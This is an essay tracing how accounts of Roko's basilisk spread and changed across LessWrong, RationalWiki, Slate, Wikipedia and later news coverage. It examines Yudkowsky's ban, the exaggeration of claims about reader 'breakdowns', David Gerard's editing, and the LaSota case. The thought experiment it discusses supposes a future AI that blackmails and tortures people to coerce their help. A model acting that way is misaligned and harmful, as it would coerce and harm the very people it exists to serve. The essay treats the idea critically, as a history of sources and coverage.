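Yudkowsky explained on Reddit in 2014 that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post. It had never occurred to him, he said, that Roko might be right about CEV, but he worried that some similar scenario might survive the obvious objections. He thought knowing about such a scenario could only hurt people, so he saw no reason to leave the post up. He was also indignant that Roko, who thought the idea might get its readers tortured, had put it on the public internet.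 He compared this to Langford's story, in which the villains spray-paint the lethal image on walls and the good guys try to scrub it off. Yudkowsky also thought he should have made clear that yelling at Roko didn't mean agreeing with him.

Yudkowsky was explaining an embarrassing episode four years later, so his account is not ideal evidence, but his 2010 comment supports it on one important point. After quoting Roko's sentence about CEV, he wrote only of "superintelligences" and "distant blackmailers", and he suggested that a Friendly AI would probably act to cancel out the effects of blackmail. So even in that heated comment, he thought of the Friendly AI as protection against the threat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he believed Roko's version.

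Yudkowsky may still have thought that part of the subject was harmful. Commenting on Bensinger's post, the user V_V took Yudkowsky's 2010 outburst as evidence that he considered the argument plausible enough to be developed into a correct one, and that he was "genuinely scared by it". The user anon85 accepted that essentially none of the other users believed Roko's argument as written, but said many of them found something similar plausible. He thought critics who mocked them for that would be unkind but correct.

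Bensinger allowed that fear played a part in the ban. He listed three motives: sparing people nightmares, worry that some variant of the argument might work, and outrage at Roko. He thought the outrage probably counted for more than the worry about a variant. He would have been very surprised if Yudkowsky saw even a 5% chance that a realistic quick fix would make the argument work on humans. anon85 suggested 10% for some viable version, which isn't very far from Bensinger's figure, though both were guessing at what Yudkowsky believed.

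anon85 then asked why, if anger was the main reason, the ban had gone on for years. It is the best point in the exchange. Anger accounts for the capital letters and perhaps for the deletion, but not for moderators who were still removing comments long afterwards. Another user's answer was that Yudkowsky expected "sufficiently clever idiots competing to shoot off their own feet" to find a way of doing it. That amounts to saying that he thought there might be something to find, which is also what Yudkowsky said in 2014. The correction holds if the claim is that he didn't ban the post because he accepted Roko's argument. It fails if readers conclude that he saw no danger in the area.

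ChristianKl defended this kind of worry as the habit of a good safety engineer, who adds precautions even without a specific reason to expect a failure. He said German nuclear power stations train their office staff not to cut themselves on paper. anon85 replied that engineers make code safer by letting many people inspect it, and ChristianKl answered that the careful thing to do with dangerous code is not to run it. But the paper-cut training has little downside, while the ban made the argument famous and hid the rebuttals, so the ban needed a better justification than general caution.

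Yudkowsky's justification was that the post could not benefit anyone. V_V disagreed, since LessWrong was a forum for discussing AI safety and Roko had described a possible failure in a proposed design. Bensinger thought a real danger of this kind should be raised privately first, but a reply pointed out that there was no secret mailing list of everyone who might one day build an AI. The page's two main corrections conflict here. If Roko was criticizing the plan for Friendly AI, as Bensinger insists, then his post had at least one possible use, and Yudkowsky was wrong to describe it as all risk and no benefit.

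Bensinger criticized the ban as a strategy. He wrote that Yudkowsky shouldn't have scolded Roko in public if someone might have been able to repair the argument, and that if nobody could, a continuing ban was a poor way to teach people about real information hazards. He also put much of the blame for the rumors on LessWrong's moderation. V_V had been harsher a year before in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, writing that Yudkowsky had no right to complain about people learning of the basilisk from RationalWiki when he had censored the subject on LessWrong.

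### What each article leaves out

LessWrong's page quotes most of Yudkowsky's first 2010 comment, including the parts that embarrass him, then goes straight to the deletion, leaving out the notice he put up in place of the post. The page mentions that one person at SIAI had nightmares before the post, but not that Yudkowsky afterwards reported psychological damage to some readers. The omission is strange because the notice would help the page's case by showing that Yudkowsky was already writing in 2010 that he hoped the ideas were false.

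RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* has the notice in full, but its 2021 text cuts off the first comment after the warning not to think about distant blackmailers in sufficient detail. Readers therefore miss both Yudkowsky's doubt, a few lines later, that anyone knew enough to be at risk and his more alarmed closing remarks. Because the cut removes the best evidence of his alarm as well as of his doubt, it doesn't look like an attempt to make him seem more frightened than he was. The editors also quote his 2014 statement of the same doubt, but in a footnote to the advice for worried readers, far from the outburst it would help to explain.

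## How the two accounts reached the press, scholars and Wikipedia

Most people who know of Roko's basilisk have probably never read either wiki's article and came across it in a magazine, in a news story about Elon Musk or on Wikipedia. LessWrong users have long suspected that RationalWiki's version is behind much of that coverage. They think the ban left RationalWiki as the main source, journalists took the story from there, and Wikipedia's editors then cited the journalists. There is good evidence for the first and last steps, but little evidence that journalists took the story from RationalWiki.

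### Slate and the charge of citogenesis

By the summer of 2014, some people already saw LessWrong as a kind of religion. In a MetaFilter thread from 15 June, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), the user shivohum wrote that LessWrong's members were as rational "as Objectivists are objective or Scientologists are scientific". The comment received 61 favorites.

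A month later, on 17 July, Slate published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" by its columnist David Auerbach. He described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" by the basilisk, and wrote that he worried less about the idea than about "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality". Rob Bensinger later objected that Auerbach had not addressed how many users, if any, believed the argument.

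Auerbach may have used RationalWiki, but nobody has shown that he did. David Gerard, the RationalWiki editor, said that the Slate article neither mentioned RationalWiki's article nor linked to it. Auerbach did quote Yudkowsky's angry first comment, which LessWrong had deleted and RationalWiki had preserved in a screenshot. RationalWiki is therefore a likely source, though other sites also had copies of the deleted material.

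In October 2015, Bensinger objected to RationalWiki's hint that somebody had used the basilisk to win converts or raise money, for which the site gave no example. He thought other sites had picked up the claim through citogenesis, in which publications repeat an unsupported claim from a wiki and are then cited as evidence for it. He quoted two of these sites. A writer at Outer Places said Roko had claimed that "we should all be working to appease an omnipotent AI", and the moral of a Business Insider article was that readers had better help the robots or be killed by them.

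Both writers described the basilisk as advice to help the AI, the mistake Bensinger complained about. But he didn't show that either of them had read RationalWiki, and he presented the whole sequence as his own reconstruction. Anyone who had heard only a one-line summary of the basilisk could have made the same mistake. He also gave no example of the last step in citogenesis, where a wiki cites the press for a claim that the press got from a wiki.

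Slate's influence on later writers is easier to document. Grunge's popular retelling, *Roko's Basilisk*, credits Slate for the story that the post caused "such uproar and stress in users" that Yudkowsky deleted the thread.

### A comic, a couple and the Streisand effect

The xkcd comic of November 2014 sent more readers looking for an explanation at a time when RationalWiki's article was the first one they would find. LessWrong's users were by then discussing the basilisk fairly openly, despite the ban. Yudkowsky joined their thread about the comic himself, in a comment of 21 November that appears among the references in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*

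Another wave of coverage came in May 2018. The singer Grimes had put a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for her 2015 song "Flesh Without Blood". Elon Musk, whom Roko had mentioned in his original post, tweeted the same pun in 2018 and contacted her. She said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke. Vice and Live Science then explained the thought experiment to readers who wanted to know how Musk and Grimes had met.

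In The Conversation, Sophie Ward explained Roko's basilisk through Newcomb's problem and said the paradox depends on whether the player believes the predictor is infallible. That is a mistake, because taking one box pays more on average even when the predictor is right only 51% of the time. Wikipedia's editors now cite her article in their passage on the problem.

The usual explanation for this attention is the Streisand effect. Both wikis mention it, and Wikipedia's editors, citing Singler, call it the likely reason. Houshalter, a LessWrong user, objected that people only hear about censorship when it fails. He said a bot run by moderators of Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. He is right that one famous failure is weak evidence about censorship in general, but his example differs from Yudkowsky's case because the Reddit moderators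 worked quietly.

### From "psychological damage" to "nervous breakdowns"

One claim about the basilisk changed a good deal as writers passed it on.

| Where it appeared | What happened to readers |
|---|---|
| Roko's post, July 2010 | One person at SIAI had "terrible nightmares" |
| Yudkowsky's deletion notice, July 2010 | "Actual psychological damage to at least some readers" |
| An article in the Observer | According to rumor, one reader had a nervous breakdown |
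| Slate, July 2014 | Yudkowsky said Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown" |
| Wikipedia's article on LessWrong, as of 2024 | Yudkowsky had stated that some readers had nervous breakdowns |
| Wikipedia's article on the basilisk, November 2026 | "Reports of panicked users", later dismissed as exaggerated or inconsequential |

Auerbach, or someone he relied on, seems to have turned Yudkowsky's "damage" into near-breakdowns. Wikipedia's editors changed these to actual breakdowns and gave them as the reason for the ban.

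A reader who found this bizarre asked LessWrong's users whether it was true. They said it wasn't, but nobody could supply a denial that Wikipedia's editors would accept as a source. One of them pointed out that there is no way to cite Yudkowsky not saying something. A former Wikipedia administrator correctly answered that editors who want to keep a claim have to support it, and that none of the three sources behind this one did. Slate's article comes closest, but it reports only that people were at the point of breakdown, not that they had one.

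The former administrator thought the whole chain went back to Roko's remark about nightmares, and another user called the claim almost entirely fabricated. Both went too far, because Yudkowsky's notice does refer to damage to more than one reader, and he thought that damage was enough to justify the deletion. Wikipedia's editors were right that he had reported harm to several people, and partly right about his reasons, but they had no evidence for the diagnosis. LessWrong users who relied on their own wiki page would not have known what the notice said, because the page leaves it out.

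In the same discussion, a LessWrong user passed on a message from the person who had probably had the nightmares. This person, a visiting fellow at SIAI in 2009 and 2010, recalled being anxious about acausal blackmail and simulations in general, not about the basilisk in particular. The person said the anxiety had never amounted to a nervous breakdown and hadn't been a problem for about ten years. The testimony is anonymous and second-hand, but it is consistent with Roko's post, which mentioned only nightmares.

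At least one other reader was in distress. In *Open thread, February 15-28, 2013* (2013), a LessWrong user asked whether the site had any way to deal with mental health issues that posts had triggered, "specifically, the forbidden Roko post", and said they didn't know who to turn to. The request makes Gerard's story about emails from worried readers more believable, because RationalWiki's separate article dates from about the same time.

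One commenter thought Wikipedia's wording was accurate enough in light of a recent post about life at MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. *Occupational Infohazards*, apparently a follow-up to that post, opens with a warning about "severe mental health problems and terrifying thought experiments". But it describes personal experience in and around those organizations, and LessWrong users disagreed about what had caused the problems, so it is poor evidence for what happened to Roko's readers in July 2010.

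The milder wording of November 2026 is in a different Wikipedia article, so it isn't evidence that anyone corrected the old sentence. It may also be too mild. Its editors cite three sources for the statement about panicked users, and two of them are LessWrong's wiki page and Yudkowsky himself.

### David Gerard's edits

Much of the suspicion about Wikipedia concerns Gerard, who has been an administrator there since 2004 and has edited RationalWiki more than 30,000 times. In *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Eruditorum Press), his friend Elizabeth Sandifer calls him the "primary author" of RationalWiki's basilisk article. In *Reliable Sources* (2024), the pseudonymous writer tracingwoodgrains reviews his edits on both sites.

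Some LessWrong users started a short Wikipedia article about their site in 2014. The records show that Sandstein, not fellow administrator Gerard, brought the basilisk to Wikipedia by adding a section on it the day after Slate published Auerbach's piece. Gerard made his first small changes to it a day later.

He later became the article's most frequent editor. In 2015 he removed a large block of favorable material, saying that an article "should not read like publicity material". When other editors merged the basilisk section with the site's history, he separated them again. He tried to keep a statement implying that the taboo had lasted five years, lost the dispute, and restored the statement six months later. In 2018 he deleted the news of LessWrong's redesign because no reliable source had reported it.

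tracingwoodgrains infers that Gerard wanted to tie LessWrong to the basilisk and to neoreaction, and to remove anything positive. The article explains this as the revenge of a man who had once enjoyed LessWrong and came to feel that the internet he loved had betrayed him. Its author admits to strong opinions at the start and writes near the end, "I can't pretend to be neutral here, of course."

Gerard declined to comment, saying he couldn't see it as a productive use of his time, so his defense has to come from what he wrote on Wikipedia. He answered objections there by asking what the reliable sources said. If something wasn't in one, he wrote, "then the real world didn't care." This is a fairly good answer for the basilisk, because Wikipedia's editors are supposed to follow published coverage and Slate had made the basilisk the best-known thing about LessWrong. He could also defend the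 five-year figure, since the ban formally lasted that long, although the editors who disagreed with him could point out that users had been discussing the subject before it ended.

The defense is weaker where Gerard helped produce the sources. He spent months researching and editing *Neoreaction: A Basilisk*, a book by Sandifer that cites RationalWiki's basilisk article. Adam Riggio, a friend of Sandifer's, reviewed the book, and Gerard then cited the review in Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. That comes close to citogenesis in the strict sense, and tracingwoodgrains documents each step. But Gerard was using the review to connect LessWrong with neoreaction, not to support the story about breakdowns or the misreading of Roko's purpose. (Riggio's review was still on the reading list of Wikipedia's basilisk article in November 2026.)

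Gerard boasted that he had sent a New York Times reporter "SO MUCH material" for an article about the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. There is no similar evidence that he helped Auerbach.

He also exaggerated at times. In a Wikipedia dispute about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, he wrote that its members kept rating "give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk" as an incredibly valuable cause. RationalWiki's article doesn't go nearly that far. Wikipedia's editors eventually banned Gerard from editing articles about Alexander because of a conflict of interest.

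Some of the best criticism of the investigation came from LessWrong users, who might have been expected to like it. One struggled throughout to separate the facts from the story and found the style "a little too Dark Artsy", meaning that it would persuade readers whether or not it was true. Another, who had dealt with Gerard online and found him baffling, still did after reading the article, because it asserted his motives without showing them. tracingwoodgrains replied that the opinions were marked as opinions, and that nobody would have read an hour-long article about Wikipedia edits without a story. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter thought the article understated LessWrong's links with neoreaction. None of these critics disputed the edit records, which are a much firmer basis for judging Gerard than the theory about his feelings.

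### What LessWrong's page contributed

In November 2026, Wikipedia's basilisk article cited LessWrong's page twelve times, more than any other source. It cited Slate ten times and didn't cite RationalWiki at all. Relying most on a wiki page written by LessWrong users is odd, given how much Gerard had insisted on reliable sources. The article also includes Bensinger's view, attributed to him, that Roko was arguing against building such an AI.

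The borrowing has probably led to at least one error. According to Wikipedia's article, Roko "stipulated" that two agents using timeless decision theory can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and then considered two agents who know each other's source code but live at different times. This looks like the Alice and Bob story, which LessWrong's page uses to explain the argument. If so, Wikipedia's editors have credited Roko with an explanation somebody else wrote five years later. That would be the same sort of mistake Bensinger complained about, but with LessWrong's wiki as the source.

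Wikipedia's editors also write that Yudkowsky called the basilisk "a genuinely dangerous thought". His sentence was about how clever a person has to be to come up with such a thought. He has said that reading it as a description of Roko's post misinterprets him, though that reading is a natural one. The editors don't mention his objection where they quote him.

Scholars have used both wikis. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler cites LessWrong's page and RationalWiki's general article on LessWrong. She also relied on RationalWiki for the deleted post and a screenshot of Yudkowsky's reply. She writes that the post caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, and argues that expecting the Singularity to be a being with aims of its own can be a case of implicit religion, in which secular commitments take a religious form. Singler treats this resemblance to religion as a subject for anthropology.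 RationalWiki's editors had treated it mainly as a joke, and her references can't show whether she got the idea from them.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how either wiki has affected public opinion, so the only evidence is anecdotal. One LessWrong user read Wikipedia's article on the site before exploring further, and got the impression that LessWrong was mostly right but oddly fixated on the basilisk. A friend of this user dismissed everyone on LessWrong as an idiot "because basilisk thing", probably after reading the same article.

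### Ziz LaSota and the coverage since 2025

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota "could not stop thinking about the basilisk" (Beam, 2025, *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I.*). She wrote on her blog that she had come to believe that, if she kept trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe. LaSota had belonged to the rationalist scene in the San Francisco Bay Area before breaking with it. Prosecutors describe her as the leader of a group they connect with several killings. When the article came out, she faced firearms and other charges but none for carrying out a killing, and one of her lawyers said she was innocent.

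LaSota's fear differs somewhat from Roko's argument. His AI is benevolent and punishes people who do too little to help, while she feared hostile AIs that would punish her for trying to save the world. Her fear is closer to the variants that Yudkowsky said he was worried about in 2010, or to the opposite AI that he used as a counterargument. Still, she clearly believed in a threat of this kind, so it would be wrong to say that no one took the idea seriously. LessWrong's page says only that users broadly rejected the argument, which is compatible with one believer.

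Beam doesn't blame the basilisk for the violence, and writes that revenge and mental health problems seemed to matter more than ideology. Other writers have been less careful. In March 2025, before the Times report, The Nation (2025) called the basilisk "a traumatizing thought experiment" for "many Rationalists", which is hard to reconcile with the 89 people who reported any current worry in the 2016 survey. Futurism, retelling the Times report, describes LaSota as "obsessed" with the basilisk.

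By March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* said that LaSota "believes the basilisk to be real". The blogger Person asked whether anyone could be foolish enough to believe the idea, and used that sentence as his answer. By November, Wikipedia's editors had softened the sentence to say that the Times had reported LaSota's preoccupation with the idea.

They also corrected a quotation from Auerbach. He had written in Slate that the singularity, as Yudkowsky and many others on LessWrong imagined it, would produce "the machine equivalent of God itself". The March version had dropped the word "machine" and applied the remark to the basilisk as well.

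Another mistake was still on Wikipedia in November. Its editors presented Anna Salamon's remark about "doomsday cult dynamics" as a comment on what LaSota's group believed, but in the Times she was referring to the all-or-nothing way people in the wider rationalist movement talk about AI.

Writers who think the fear of superintelligent AI is irrational still cite the basilisk. RationalWiki's editors did so early on, and the 2021 text of their *Roko's basilisk* opens with a quotation in which the investor Marc Andreessen calls AI "scaremongering" lunacy. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) treats belief in superintelligence as a substitute for lost faith and suggests that Yudkowsky's Orthodox Jewish childhood may be part of the explanation. This guess about why people believe in superintelligence doesn't help decide whether they are right.

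*I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a commentary on AI "Doomers", quotes Slate's sentence about users at the point of breakdown as an example of "what kind of crazy underlies all this SuperAI nonsense". The writer concedes that some of the people concerned say they don't believe any version of the basilisk, but thinks the story shows what powers they imagine a superintelligence would have.
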